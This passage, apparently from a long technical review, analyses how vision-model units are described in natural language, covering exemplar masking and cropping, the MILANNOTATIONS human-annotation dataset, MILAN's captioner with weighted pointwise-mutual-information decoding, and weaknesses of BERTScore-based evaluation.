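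The method crops the largest regions, skipping any whose IoU with an earlier crop reaches a limit η. The paper gives η = 4 for all experiments, but IoU can't exceed 1, so this limit would never exclude a crop. It may be a misprint for 0.4, or the filter may have done nothing, and the released code should show which. The effect is probably small either way, because separate regions of the same map seldom have boxes that overlap much.

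Unlike the percentile rule, Otsu's method computes a new threshold for each map. It would select the same four cells if every value in the example were a hundred times smaller. It therefore marks a "foreground" even when the unit hardly fired, whereas a percentile mask would be empty.

Two later steps reduce this problem. Bai and colleagues crop only the images that activate the unit most, then run the crops through the network. A crop becomes an exemplar only if its own mean activation is high enough to put it among the top images. This checks that the region can activate the unit without its surroundings, which black masking alone doesn't do. The check is imperfect because enlarging a crop to the network's usual input size changes the scale of everything in it.

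### Local and whole-image concepts

Bai and colleagues pool the crops with the original images because some concepts are visible in part of an image (local concepts) and others only in the whole image (holistic concepts). In one of their examples, the crops for unit 64 in layer 1 show only "blue", while the full images show an "aquatic" theme. In another, the crops for unit 120 in layer 3 are so narrow that the captioner tends to name things that aren't there. Including two uncropped images among the exemplars makes it clearer that the theme is dogs.

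The second example is convincing, but the first may show the opposite of what Bai and colleagues intend. The network appears to be ResNet-50, in which each layer 1 activation depends on a patch about 35 pixels wide, or 2.4% of the area of a 224-pixel image. A unit with this receptive field can detect a shade of blue or a rippled texture, but it can't distinguish a blue patch of lagoon from a blue patch of painted wall. Ranking by mean activation favours pictures that are blue all over, and many of those show water. So "blue" probably describes the unit better than "aquatic", which describes the probe images. By layer 3 the receptive field is larger than the image, so a unit there can respond to a whole dog.

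This suggests that the describer should see about as much of the image as the unit's receptive field covers, so the amount would vary by layer. Hernandez and colleagues already define exemplar sets this way for convolutional units. Pooling crops with full images instead applies the same mixture to every layer.

Even with pooling, a description may not stay local when it should. Bai and colleagues report a layer 3 unit that they think responds to animal ears. Their method's description left out the ears and added that the animals were resting, which sounds like a caption for a whole picture.

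*Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat et al., 2023) presents FALCON, which describes units from crops alone. According to *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating neuron descriptions, FALCON locates the important region of each top image with GradCAM, which uses gradients to highlight the parts of an image that influence an output. It crops to that region and uses CLIP to compare the crops with captions from LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned images. It keeps the five best captions and removes concepts that appear in the least activating images.

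Bai and colleagues object that FALCON relies solely on cropping to filter out spurious concepts. This seems unfair, because FALCON's final step also filters them, using images on which the unit did not fire. They have a stronger objection that FALCON misses concepts that depend on the whole image, a limitation they say Kalibhat and colleagues acknowledge. For the unit that detects grass near animals, the crops may show only grass. If the least activating images include empty lawns, the final step also deletes "grass", leaving nothing useful.

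### Heatmaps on the intact image

A heatmap colours the active region but leaves the whole picture visible. This suits relations such as "beside" or "facing", where a tight mask could hide one of the two objects. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) tested heatmaps on SAE features of models that take images and text, while looking for features that changed when a language model learned to handle images.

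GPT-4o-mini wrote a one-sentence description of each feature from up to five of its top samples, each an image with its text. The description was then checked against other samples, some that activated the feature and some chosen at random, to see whether it fitted them. Using heatmaps instead of plain images typically raised the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.2.

That would be a large improvement, but there is little evidence for it. Batra and colleagues call the results early, and they don't say how many features they tested or how much the gain varied. The number of test samples also matters, because with five positive and five negative samples, a feature's F1 rises from 0.6 to 0.8 if the model finds one more positive and raises one fewer false alarm.

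Another problem with the design is that, in the heatmap condition, the model also saw heatmaps when it checked the descriptions. The heatmaps may have made the samples easier to classify without improving the descriptions. Checking both sets of descriptions on the same plain images would separate the two effects.

These heatmaps also don't show the feature's own activation. Batra and colleagues trained the sparse autoencoders for this work on activations at text positions, which don't correspond to places in the image. They instead estimated which attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions) contribute most to the feature, and plotted where those heads attend. For questions about one thing being "on top of" another, one of the highest-ranked heads attended to the relevant objects, while the lowest-ranked heads did not.

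Even a well-placed heatmap can exaggerate the role of the image. Batra and colleagues replaced the images given to PaliGemma 2, one of their three models, with plain grey ones and left the text unchanged. Mean activation fell by 36.8% for features for reading text in images, but by only 8.3% for features for spatial relations. Most of the spatial features' activation therefore seems to come from the text or from a constant background level. The description may still be correct, since the describer also receives the text, but a bright patch on the heatmap is weak evidence that this part of the picture made the feature fire.

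A heatmap doesn't stop a describer from naming the most prominent object either. In Ferrando and colleagues' selected features, the mistaken animal descriptions were far more common with a heatmap than with a black mask. This is compatible with Batra and colleagues' result, because they compared heatmaps with unmarked images, and heatmaps probably improve on those. Black masks are likely to be better when the concept lies entirely inside the active region, and heatmaps when it involves something outside.

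### Why position means less in a transformer

All these methods assume that the image region where a unit fires is what caused it to fire. This is nearly guaranteed in an early convolutional layer, because nothing outside the small receptive field can affect the activation, but it becomes less certain in deeper layers as the receptive field grows.

In a vision transformer it disappears at the first attention layer. In simplified form, attention updates the list of numbers x_i at patch i like this:

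x_i ← x_i + Σ_j a_ij V x_j

Here a_ij is the share of its attention that patch i gives to patch j, and V is a learned matrix. Suppose a patch of bare floor gives 70% of its attention to pills elsewhere in the picture. Most of the information that attention adds to the floor patch may be about the pills, and a unit in the next layer can fire at the floor patch because of the pills.

This is probably what happened with Han and colleagues' "Despair" feature. A black mask or a crop based on the activation map would show the floor and hide the pills. Widening the visible area by one patch would help only if the pills were next to it. A heatmap would highlight the wrong place but leave the pills visible. Han and colleagues found such mismatches in only a minority of features, so the map is usually a reasonable guide.

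Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, build the mask from a test of what drives the unit. They copy each top image many times, cover a different spot in each copy, and run the copies through the network. The score of a spot is the change in activation when it is covered:

|f(covered image) − f(original image)|

Zhao and colleagues average the covered areas, weighting each by its score, which is the drop in the unit's activation when that area is covered. They then turn the resulting map of the important region into a mask. If the unit's activation is 10, and it falls to 4 with the pills covered and to 9.5 with the floor covered, the scores are 6 and 0.5. The mask will then show the pills, even if the activation map peaks elsewhere. They used the procedure on convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and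 got descriptions such as "a clock face with numbers or markings". They don't compare these masks with ordinary activation masks, so we don't know how much they improve the descriptions.

The procedure needs far more computation. Zhao and colleagues move the covered spot three pixels at a time, which takes roughly 5,000 runs per image for a small spot on a 224-pixel image. The scores can also mislead. If a picture contains two dogs and either is enough to activate the unit, covering one may change little, so both get low scores. And because the score ignores the direction of the change, a region that suppresses the unit counts as much as one that drives it.

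A check that takes much less compute is to run each masked image through the model once more. If the unit fires about as strongly as before, the visible patches were probably enough to activate it. If the activation drops sharply, something in the hidden area may have mattered, although a mostly black image is unusual input and could itself affect the unit.

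## Human descriptions of image sets as training data

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced MILANNOTATIONS, a dataset of human descriptions from which MILAN's captioner learned to describe sets of images with the active regions marked. Other researchers have since used the dataset to train and compare captioners. Bai and colleagues think these comparisons are unreliable, because a single meaningless word did better on average than any method they tested.

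### Why ordinary captions would not do

Large captioning datasets already existed, such as Conceptual Captions, which has three million images with text. But their captions describe single scenes, not what marked regions in several images share, and they leave out details that a unit may respond to. A caption for a harbour photograph might read "boats at sunset", but a useful description of a unit that fires on the upper edges of the boats would be something like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

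Hernandez and colleagues also wanted the regions to resemble those the captioner would later describe, so they used regions from the images that most activated real units.

Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues (2023), in *DeViL*, call human descriptions of image sets costly to collect at scale and train their system mainly on Conceptual Captions. They randomly drop locations and layers from the image features during training so that the system can learn to describe one location from captions of whole images. This works for one location in one image, but to describe units, they too train on MILANNOTATIONS.

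The units come from seven models:

| Model | Task | Units, ImageNet version | Units, Places365 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Classifying images | 1,152 | 1,376 |
| ResNet152 | Classifying images | 3,904 | 3,904 |
| BigGAN | Generating images | 3,744 | 4,992 |
| DINO | Learning image features without labels | 1,200 | – |

That makes 20,272 units, and three people described each one, for about 60,000 descriptions. (The web page for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives 17,000 units. At three each, that would make only 51,000 descriptions, yet the page also mentions nearly 60,000, so the lower unit count is probably out of date.)

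BigGAN supplies 43% of the units, while DINO, the only transformer, supplies 6% (the first 100 units in each of its 12 layers). All seven models were trained on either ImageNet or Places365, a collection of scene photographs. A captioner trained on these descriptions therefore gets few examples from transformers and probably almost none of specialised pictures such as medical scans.

### What the annotators did

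Hernandez and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each unit, a worker saw the 15 images that activated it most, with the active regions highlighted. The researchers asked the worker to write one sentence to "summarize everything shown inside the highlighted regions in the images". They told workers that the regions might all show the same thing or several different things, and asked them not to mention that they were describing highlighted regions.

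The word "everything" matters for units that respond to more than one kind of thing. Elsewhere, the paper describes the task as stating what the regions have in common. If a unit fires on dog faces and cupcakes, a worker summarizing everything would name both, while a worker stating what they share might write "round things with dark spots". The workers' answers include both kinds of description.

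To qualify, workers needed an approval rate of at least 95% on the site and at least 100 approved tasks. They also had to pass a short test in which they picked the best caption for each of two units. Hernandez and colleagues chose these units by hand from VGG-16, a network outside the dataset.

Workers had up to an hour per unit, but in early trials they needed about 30 seconds. They earned $0.08 per description, or $9.60 an hour at that speed, above the US federal minimum wage. The whole dataset would then have taken about 500 hours and cost about $4,900 in pay. At the same rate, three descriptions for each of the 131,072 features in Zhang and colleagues' sparse autoencoder, which covers one layer of one model, would cost about $31,000.

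Thirty seconds is little time to look at 15 images and write a sentence, and the paper's quality controls all apply before a worker starts, so some careless answers seem inevitable. When Bai and colleagues later hired people from the same site to rate finished descriptions, they required each person to have 10,000 approved tasks and still discarded about a quarter of the responses as inconsistent.

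### How well the annotators agree

Here are all three descriptions for each of three units:

| Unit | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer conv4, unit 212 | the legs of animals | legs of birds and animals | upper portion of animal legs |
| AlexNet, layer conv3, unit 290 | whiskers of animals and flowers | items with many thin lines in a row | lines radiating out from a common nucleus |
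| ResNet152, layer4, unit 1335 | chains, poles and animals | long, thin objects | brown snakes |

The annotators of unit 212 clearly saw the same thing. For unit 290, one person listed objects and the other two described a shape those objects share, so all three could be right. The descriptions of unit 1335 are harder to reconcile. "Long, thin objects" covers chains, poles and snakes, but "brown snakes" leaves out chains and poles, so it probably fits only some of the images.

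Hernandez and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with BERTScore. The averages for the ImageNet and Places365 versions of each model were 0.25 and 0.27 for AlexNet, 0.21 and 0.17 for ResNet152, and 0.26 and 0.24 for BigGAN. The average for DINO was 0.23. These scores appear to be rescaled, so random pairs would score about zero.

This is low agreement, but BERTScore is also lower when people express the same idea in different words. These averages don't show how many units are like 212 and how many are like 1335. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that some models have clearer exemplars than others. Another possible reason ResNet152 scores lowest is that more than half of its units come from its last layer, where annotators used their widest vocabulary (1,728 different words for the ImageNet version and 1,970 for the Places365 version).

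### How the wording changes with depth

The workers wrote short phrases more often than sentences, and their descriptions averaged about 4.5 words. Their word choice depended on how far the layer was from the image. The table gives adjectives and nouns as percentages of all words for the annotated layers nearest to and farthest from the image. BigGAN turns random numbers into an image, so its last layer is the nearest one.

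| Model | Adjectives, nearest | Adjectives, farthest | Nouns, nearest | Nouns, farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 24.3 | 10.2 | 37.5 | 46.0 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 26.8 | 17.6 | 38.4 | 45.8 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 11.8 | 8.6 | 43.8 | 47.8 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 11.1 | 5.5 | 47.3 | 46.3 |
| BigGAN, ImageNet | 22.8 | 7.8 | 53.6 | 52.4 |
| BigGAN, Places365 | 13.5 | 5.4 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
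| DINO, ImageNet | 12.7 | 7.5 | 45.7 | 52.4 |

In all seven models, adjectives are more common in the descriptions of neurons in layers near the image than in those of neurons in distant layers. Nouns are more common for distant layers in five models and slightly less common in the other two. Hernandez and colleagues take this as a sign that layers near the image handle colours and other low-level properties, while distant layers handle objects and scenes, which fits what other methods have found. Some of the shift could also come from what the annotators were able to see, because a small highlighted patch may show a colour clearly without showing what the object is.

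### The "depictions" baseline

Bai and colleagues tried using a dataset of human descriptions as reference answers for evaluating automatic methods, with 103 randomly chosen units from the ImageNet version of ResNet152. They kept only units they considered reliable, meaning that at least two of the three annotations had a CLIP similarity above 0.81.

The Describe-and-Dissect paper tests its own method along with MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to pick a label from a list. It also tests giving every unit the same description, "depictions". The table shows the average similarity to the human annotations on three measures. The second, mpnet, is the cosine between vectors from a sentence-encoding model.

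| Description | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Depictions" for every unit | 0.7864 | 0.2496 | 0.8541 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.7766 | 0.1089 | 0.8489 |
| MILAN | 0.7698 | 0.1391 | 0.8472 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.7390 | 0.1970 | 0.8368 |
| Annotators compared with each other | 0.7884 | 0.1215 | 0.8482 |

The meaningless word "depictions" scored higher than every method on all three measures. More worryingly, the last row shows that people's descriptions matched each other no better than "depictions" matched them, apart from a lead of 0.002 in CLIP similarity. So even a person describing these units would probably not have clearly outscored "depictions".

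The result varies by layer. On CLIP similarity, "depictions" had its largest lead over Describe-and-Dissect in layer 1 (0.7746 against 0.7454) but was slightly behind in layer 4 (0.7820 against 0.7825). Describe-and-Dissect also led in layer 4 on BERTScore. The annotations may therefore be more usable for deep layers, though the 0.0005 lead on CLIP similarity is not evidence of this by itself.

Bai and colleagues attribute this to noise and disagreement among the annotators, which leave a generic description closest to all their descriptions. To see how this can happen in a simplified case, suppose the vector for each description has three parts at right angles to one another. The first is common to all short descriptions of pictures, the second reflects what this unit's images show, and the third reflects the writer's choice of words. Their squared lengths are 0.64, 0.12 and 0.24, which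 add up to 1.

- Two people describing the same unit share the common part and the unit's part, so their similarity is 0.64 + 0.12 = 0.76.
- A word with only the common part has a similarity of √0.64 = 0.80 to every description.
- A description with the common part and the unit's part, but no personal wording, would reach √0.76 ≈ 0.87.

In this example, the meaningless word scores higher than a careful person's description because it contains no personal wording. A perfectly neutral description would score higher than the word, but nobody writes one, and descriptions from automatic methods have their own characteristic phrasing. A method can therefore raise its score by producing either more accurate descriptions or blander ones, and the score doesn't show which it did.

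Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, propose that a reliable measure should give the correct description the highest score, above any that is too specific or too general. For a unit that fires on pets, "animal" should score lower than "pet". They test measures that compare a description with a unit's activations, but the principle also applies here. "Depictions" is about as general as a description of a picture can be, so similarity to these annotations fails the requirement badly.

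The filter for reliable units was also rather weak. Its threshold of 0.81 is only slightly above the average of 0.79 for "depictions", and the third annotation could describe something else entirely. A stricter filter might have produced a more useful test, although it would probably have favoured units that are easy to describe.

### Noise in a test set and in a training set

Bai and colleagues conclude that MILANNOTATIONS is unreliable as ground truth for comparing methods. Dani and colleagues used it as ground truth to compare three systems, whose average BERTScores differed by at most 0.02. They argue that small differences in BERTScore can still give a reliable ranking.

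That could be true if the systems are equally specific, since each would then gain about the same amount from the common part. But Bai and colleagues' results give little reason to rely on it. CLIP similarity and BERTScore both rank Describe-and-Dissect first, MILAN second and CLIP-Dissect third, while mpnet similarity reverses that order. Testing more units would reduce random error in these averages, but it wouldn't remove the advantage that bland descriptions have.

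Hernandez and colleagues' results may show some of this effect. MILAN's BERTScores of 0.31 to 0.38 on held-out networks are well above the annotators' agreement with each other on the same networks. Its descriptions may be closer to an average of what people write, or the scoring may have credited it with the best match among the three annotations. MILAN is unlikely to describe the images better than the people whose descriptions it was trained on. Hernandez and colleagues warn that human annotations may be noisy, and they present the comparison mainly as a "sanity check" on the trained models.

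The annotations could still work as a test if we checked whether a description is more similar to its own unit's annotations than to another unit's. "Depictions" would then score exactly at chance over all pairs of units, because it is the same for every unit. I expect this to separate the methods better, but it would still only test how well they describe the images, since the annotators never saw how the unit responds to anything else.

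If one worker in ten writes a careless description and the mistakes are unrelated, a captioner trained on 60,000 descriptions won't learn any particular mistake very strongly.

Differences in wording can still push a captioner towards vague answers. Suppose 60% of people would name the right object for a set of images, but using six different wordings, each chosen by 10%. Another 20% would write "lines", and the rest would write various other things. A captioner that learned these proportions perfectly would rank "lines" as the most likely description, although most people would have been more specific.

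MILAN shows signs of this. In the tests on held-out units, its descriptions average 2.7 words and use about 1,000 different words in total, while people's average 4.5 words and use about 4,600. Bai and colleagues also find its descriptions very generic and suspect that the noisy data is the cause. The size of the training set and the way MILAN searches for a description could also contribute, so noise is a plausible cause but not an established one.

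Habits that many workers share are a bigger problem, because more data reinforces them. If people usually name the object when the unit responds to its texture, the captioner will learn to do the same. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) makes the related criticism that models trained on such descriptions pick up biases and statistical correlations even when they score well on text similarity. It adds that a captioner trained on these annotations with one network's features performs differently on another network's. That would be a problem of coverage, which cleaner descriptions of the same seven models wouldn't solve.

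## Training a captioner on those descriptions and decoding by mutual information

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* introduced MILAN, a system that trains two models on human descriptions. A captioner estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who sees the exemplar set E would write the description d. A language model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d regardless of the unit. To describe a new unit, MILAN searches for a description that is much more probable given the unit's exemplars than it is in general.

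The captioner receives the unit's 15 top images and their masks, but no other activations and no information about the unit's network. One trained captioner can therefore describe units in many different networks, and a unit can affect its description only through the choice of images and the shape of the masks.

### Turning masked images into vectors

Hernandez and colleagues adapted their captioner from Show, Attend and Tell, an earlier model that writes a caption for a single image. That model represents the image as a list of vectors, one for each position. MILAN describes 15 images together, so it uses one vector for each image instead.

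The vectors come from a ResNet101, a convolutional network that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs. Its weights stay frozen while the rest of the captioner trains. MILAN takes its output at five depths, from the first convolutional layer to the last residual stage, because a description may need colours and textures as well as objects and scenes. At each depth, it shrinks the mask to the size of the feature map, multiplies every channel by it, and adds up the result over all positions:

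pool_c(m_j, g_ℓ(x_j)) = Σ_p m̃_j(p) · g_ℓ,c(x_j, p)

Here g_ℓ,c(x_j, p) is the value of channel c in layer ℓ at position p of image x_j, and m̃_j is the resized mask. Suppose a channel has values 6, 2, 4 and 0 at four positions, and the resized mask has values 1, 0.5, 0 and 0 at the same positions. The pooled value is 6 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 7, and the 4 adds nothing because the mask is 0 there.

MILAN joins the pooled values from all five depths into one long vector for the image:

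v_j = [pool(m_j, g_1(x_j)); … ; pool(m_j, g_5(x_j))]

With the standard ResNet101, this vector has 64 + 256 + 512 + 1,024 + 2,048 = 3,904 entries.

Adding the features over positions discards the layout of the active region. A captioner can only learn to write "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" if the encoder's features, each of which covers a neighbourhood of pixels, already contain that layout. The published formula also doesn't divide by the area of the mask. A patch of grass ten times larger than another would give a vector with entries roughly ten times as big, so exemplars with large active regions probably count for more.

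The choice of encoder also limits the descriptions. If ResNet101 produces nearly identical features for two kinds of tissue in microscope slides, MILAN can't describe them differently, even if a unit separates them perfectly.

### Writing the description word by word

The decoder is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary of it, the hidden state h, from each step to the next. The hidden state starts out as a function of the average of the 15 image vectors. At every step, the decoder calculates how much weight to give each image:

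e_j = wᵀ tanh(W_h h + W_v v_j),  α_j = exp(e_j) / Σ_i exp(e_i),  c = Σ_j α_j v_j

The vector w and the matrices W_h and W_v are learned. The weights α_j add up to 1, and c is the weighted average of the image vectors. From c, h and the previous word, the decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary. It stops after at most 15 steps. The probability of a whole description is the product of its words' probabilities, so

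log p(d | E) = Σ_t log p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}, E)

During training, Hernandez and colleagues adjust the decoder to raise the probability of the words people wrote. They also keep the single-image model's penalty, which encourages the decoder to spread its attention over the whole picture. In MILAN the attention is over exemplars, so the penalty should discourage descriptions based on only two or three of the 15. They set aside 10% of the training data and stop training when the captioner's BLEU score on it has not improved for four passes through the other 90%. BLEU measures how many short runs of words a text shares with human references.

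The model for p(d) is a simpler two-layer LSTM, trained to predict the next word of the same human descriptions without any image input. It gives a high probability to phrases that people use for many units.

### Why the most probable description is often a bland one

An ordinary captioner outputs the description with the highest p(d | E) that it can find. This favours phrases common in the training data, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) tested a captioner on photographs paired with the five most common captions from its training set, such as "a man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", keeping only captions that named something absent from the photograph. For 73% of the photographs, the captioner gave at least one of these false captions a higher probability than at least one of the true captions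 that people had written. This condition is fairly easy to meet because each photograph has several captions of each kind, but a good captioner should still rarely meet it.

Chatbots had the same problem. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained one on film subtitles, in which 0.45% of sentences contain "I don't know". Its most probable answer to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", while "Twenty-five" ranked much lower among its candidates.

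Short phrases also have an advantage because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. For a unit that fires on grass near animals, "animals" may therefore be more probable than the complete description.

### Pointwise mutual information

MILAN corrects for this by comparing the two probabilities. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a description and an exemplar set is

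pmi(d; E) = log [ p(d, E) / (p(d) p(E)) ] = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

A description has a PMI of zero if the exemplars don't change its probability at all, and a positive PMI if they raise it. "Animals" gets little credit because people write it about many units. By Bayes' theorem, the same quantity is also

pmi(d; E) = log p(E | d) − log p(E)

Because p(E) is the same for every description of a given unit, the description with the highest PMI is the one that makes the unit's exemplars most probable. "Grass around animals" predicts these exemplars better than "animals" does, because far fewer image sets fit it.

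Hernandez and colleagues found that this criterion, applied as written, tends to produce disfluent text because subtracting log p(d) discourages common function words such as "the". Li and colleagues had seen the same problem in chatbots. They call the subtracted term an "anti-language model" because it penalises fluent sentences as well as generic ones.

The language model learned from about 60,000 short descriptions, too few to estimate reliably whether a phrase has a probability of one in ten million or one in a billion. That difference changes the PMI by 4.6, so some of the highest scores will go to phrases whose probability the language model has underestimated.

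MILAN keeps only part of the correction:

wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

With λ = 0, this is ordinary captioning, and with λ = 1 it is PMI. Hernandez and colleagues use λ = 0.2. Substituting Bayes' theorem gives

wpmi(d) = (1 − λ) log p(d | E) + λ log p(E | d) + a constant

so λ = 0.2 gives 80% of the weight to how probable the description is given the exemplars, and 20% to how well it predicts them. (This assumes that the two trained models are consistent with each other, which is only approximately true.)

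MILAN also limits which descriptions it scores. It first runs a beam search with the captioner alone, keeping the 50 most probable partial descriptions after each word, and then ranks the final 50 by weighted PMI. The search removes most of the nonsense before the ranking, but it can also discard a good description, which MILAN then can't choose.

### Choosing between three descriptions

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose the beam for the grass unit contained these three candidates:

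| Candidate | log p(d given E) | log p(d) | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "animals" | −3 | −2.5 | **−3** | −3 + 0.5 = −2.5 | −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 |
| "grass around animals" | −4 | −9 | −4 | **−4 + 1.8 = −2.2** | −4 + 9 = 5 |
| "turf ungulate" | −9 | −20 | −9 | −9 + 4 = −5 | **−9 + 20 = 11** |

Ordinary captioning picks "animals", which has a probability of about 5% given the exemplars, compared with 2% for "grass around animals". Pure PMI picks "turf ungulate". Only about one person in 8,000 would write that about these images, but even fewer would write it about a random unit, so the exemplars raise its probability about 60,000-fold, compared with 150-fold for "grass around animals". At λ = 0.2, the sensible description, "grass around animals", wins by 0.3.

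The PMI of "animals" is negative. In this example, people write "animals" for 8% of units in general but only 5% of the time for this one, presumably because people who see these images tend to mention the grass.

"Grass around animals" wins for any λ between 0.15 and 0.45. Below that range "animals" scores higher, and above it "turf ungulate" does. In practice, "turf ungulate" would probably not be among the 50 candidates, and then "grass around animals" would win at λ = 1 too.

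Hernandez and colleagues took the weighted objective from Wang and colleagues, who searched for the best λ separately for each captioner and language model. The best values ranged from 0.1 to 1.0. With an LSTM language model like MILAN's, they were 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so 0.2 is a reasonable choice. Someone who replaces either model should probably tune λ again.

At this setting, the correction for length is quite weak. If we leave aside the probability of stopping, an extra word improves the score only if

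p(word | earlier words, E) > p(word | earlier words)^λ

A word that normally follows 1% of the time is worth adding at λ = 1 if the exemplars raise its probability at all, but at λ = 0.2 they have to raise it to 40%. This may be one reason why MILAN's descriptions are so much shorter than people's.

### How well MILAN matches human descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues trained MILAN on all but one of the annotated networks and compared its descriptions of the remaining network's units with the human ones. They did this for four networks, and ran three other methods on the same units. One was Network Dissection. Another was Compositional Explanations, which joins concepts from a fixed list with "and", "or" and "not". The third was the same captioner without the mutual-information step. The scores are BERTScores:

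| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioner alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The comparison with the captioner alone is the most informative, because both versions learned from the same descriptions. The mutual-information step improves the score on every network, by 0.01 to 0.08. This gain is decent evidence that the step makes the descriptions more accurate, because it should have lowered the scores if bland descriptions always scored best.

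The gaps to the other two methods are harder to interpret. MILAN learned to write in the style of the Mechanical Turk workers whose descriptions serve as the reference, while the other methods output single labels or logical formulas. This is partly why Compositional Explanations scores close to zero, and Hernandez and colleagues point to its complex formulas and smaller vocabulary. They also give examples where free text expresses something that the other methods' fixed lists of concepts can't, such as a unit for splashes of water.

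Holding out one network is also a mild test. When AlexNet trained on ImageNet is held out, the training data still includes the AlexNet trained on Places365 and three other networks trained on ImageNet. The transfer experiments are stricter because they remove a whole architecture, dataset or task. In the last column, I have averaged the published agreement between annotators over the test networks, weighted by their number of units:

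| Trained on units from | Tested on units from | MILAN's BERTScore | Annotators' agreement on the test units |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet152 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| ResNet152 | AlexNet | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Convolutional networks | DINO, a vision transformer | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| ImageNet models | Places365 models | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Places365 models | ImageNet models | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Classifiers | BigGAN, an image generator | 0.34 | 0.25 |
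| BigGAN | Classifiers | 0.27 | 0.21 |

MILAN transfers reasonably well to all of these. Its score for the transformer is similar to its scores for convolutional networks, although the captioner wasn't trained on any transformer units in that test.

Hernandez and colleagues note that transfer between tasks is asymmetric, with a score of 0.34 from classifiers to BigGAN and 0.27 in the other direction. In all three pairs they tested in both directions, the lower score is on the units that the annotators agreed about less. The asymmetry may therefore reflect how clear the test units are more than what MILAN learned from each kind of network. The amount of training data could matter too, since AlexNet supplies 2,528 units and ResNet152 supplies 7,808.

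They also trained a captioner on 90% of a single network's units and tested it on the other 10%. For ResNet152 trained on Places365, this captioner scored 0.28, while MILAN scored 0.31 without training on any units from that network. MILAN trained on about 16,400 units and the single-network captioner on about 3,500, so the extra data apparently made up for coming from other networks. For AlexNet trained on Places365, the single-network captioner did better, scoring 0.47 against MILAN's 0.37.

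That 0.47 comes from very repetitive descriptions. The captioner used only 46 different words to describe 137 units, averaging 2.5 words per description. On the ResNet152, which scored only 0.28, it used 376 different words for 390 units and averaged 4.3 words. Short, repetitive descriptions could explain part of the difference, but the pattern doesn't always hold. The highest score, 0.52, was for the BigGAN trained on Places365, where the descriptions used 245 different words and averaged 3.8 words.

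### What MILAN gets wrong

Hernandez and colleagues published 18 randomly chosen descriptions of held-out units. Many are close to what people wrote, such as "human hands" for "hands of a person". Others are too narrow, such as "dog noses" for "noses" and "grass" for "green animals and plants". For one unit, the person wrote "horizontal lines" and MILAN wrote "diagonal lines". At least one of those descriptions is wrong, but BERTScore probably rates them as very similar because they share a word and their other words appear in similar contexts. Another description mentions a sewer cover and then repeats "text on a sign" until it breaks off.

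They also present three failures of different kinds.

An AlexNet unit responds to brass instruments, among other things, but MILAN described it as "noodle dishes". A person described it as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects", so MILAN may have named only one of several things that the unit responds to. For a unit in a different network, MILAN labelled all the brass instruments as flutes. Hernandez and colleagues attribute such errors to visual concepts that were new to the captioner.

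For a BigGAN unit that a person described as "sea life", MILAN produced "similar color patterns". Subtracting log p(d) ought to discourage such generic phrases. Perhaps λ = 0.2 was too small to rule this one out, or perhaps none of the 50 candidates mentioned the sea. The second explanation seems more likely to me if the captioner's training data had few examples of sea creatures, and in that case a larger λ wouldn't have helped.

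For a DINO unit, a person wrote "the crowd" and MILAN wrote "athletes". The crowd was inside the mask, and the athletes were presumably on the field in front of it, so the part of the image outside the mask seems to have influenced MILAN's description.

Adjectives make up 19.8% of the words in MILAN's descriptions of held-out units, compared with 9.4% in the human ones. Classifiers lose accuracy faster when researchers delete units with many adjectives in their descriptions, but MILAN generated those descriptions, so some of the adjectives may reflect the captioner's tendency to use them rather than the units.

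The descriptions can be useful despite these errors. Hernandez and colleagues used them to find 142 units for human faces in classifiers trained on photographs with blurred faces. They also used them to pick 13 text-detecting units in another classifier, and deleting those units raised its accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on images with misleading written labels.

### Changing the decoder: MAMI

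MILAN often gives one short phrase when a unit's images show many things. Fauzulhaq, Parwitayasa and colleagues (2024), in *MAMI*, suspected that MILAN's decoder works poorly on long descriptions, and changed how it weights the images. MAMI adds together the results of three attention calculations, the first of which is MILAN's own formula. The second, Luong attention, replaces the tanh step with a direct product between the hidden state and each image vector. The third is self-attention, the mechanism used in transformers.

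They worked only with the three networks trained on Places365, because they couldn't get the ImageNet images that go with the annotations. The original division into training and test units wasn't public either, so they made their own and retrained MILAN on it. These are the BERTScores:

| Decoder | AlexNet | ResNet152 | BigGAN | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN, retrained | 0.403 | 0.311 | 0.531 | 0.473 |
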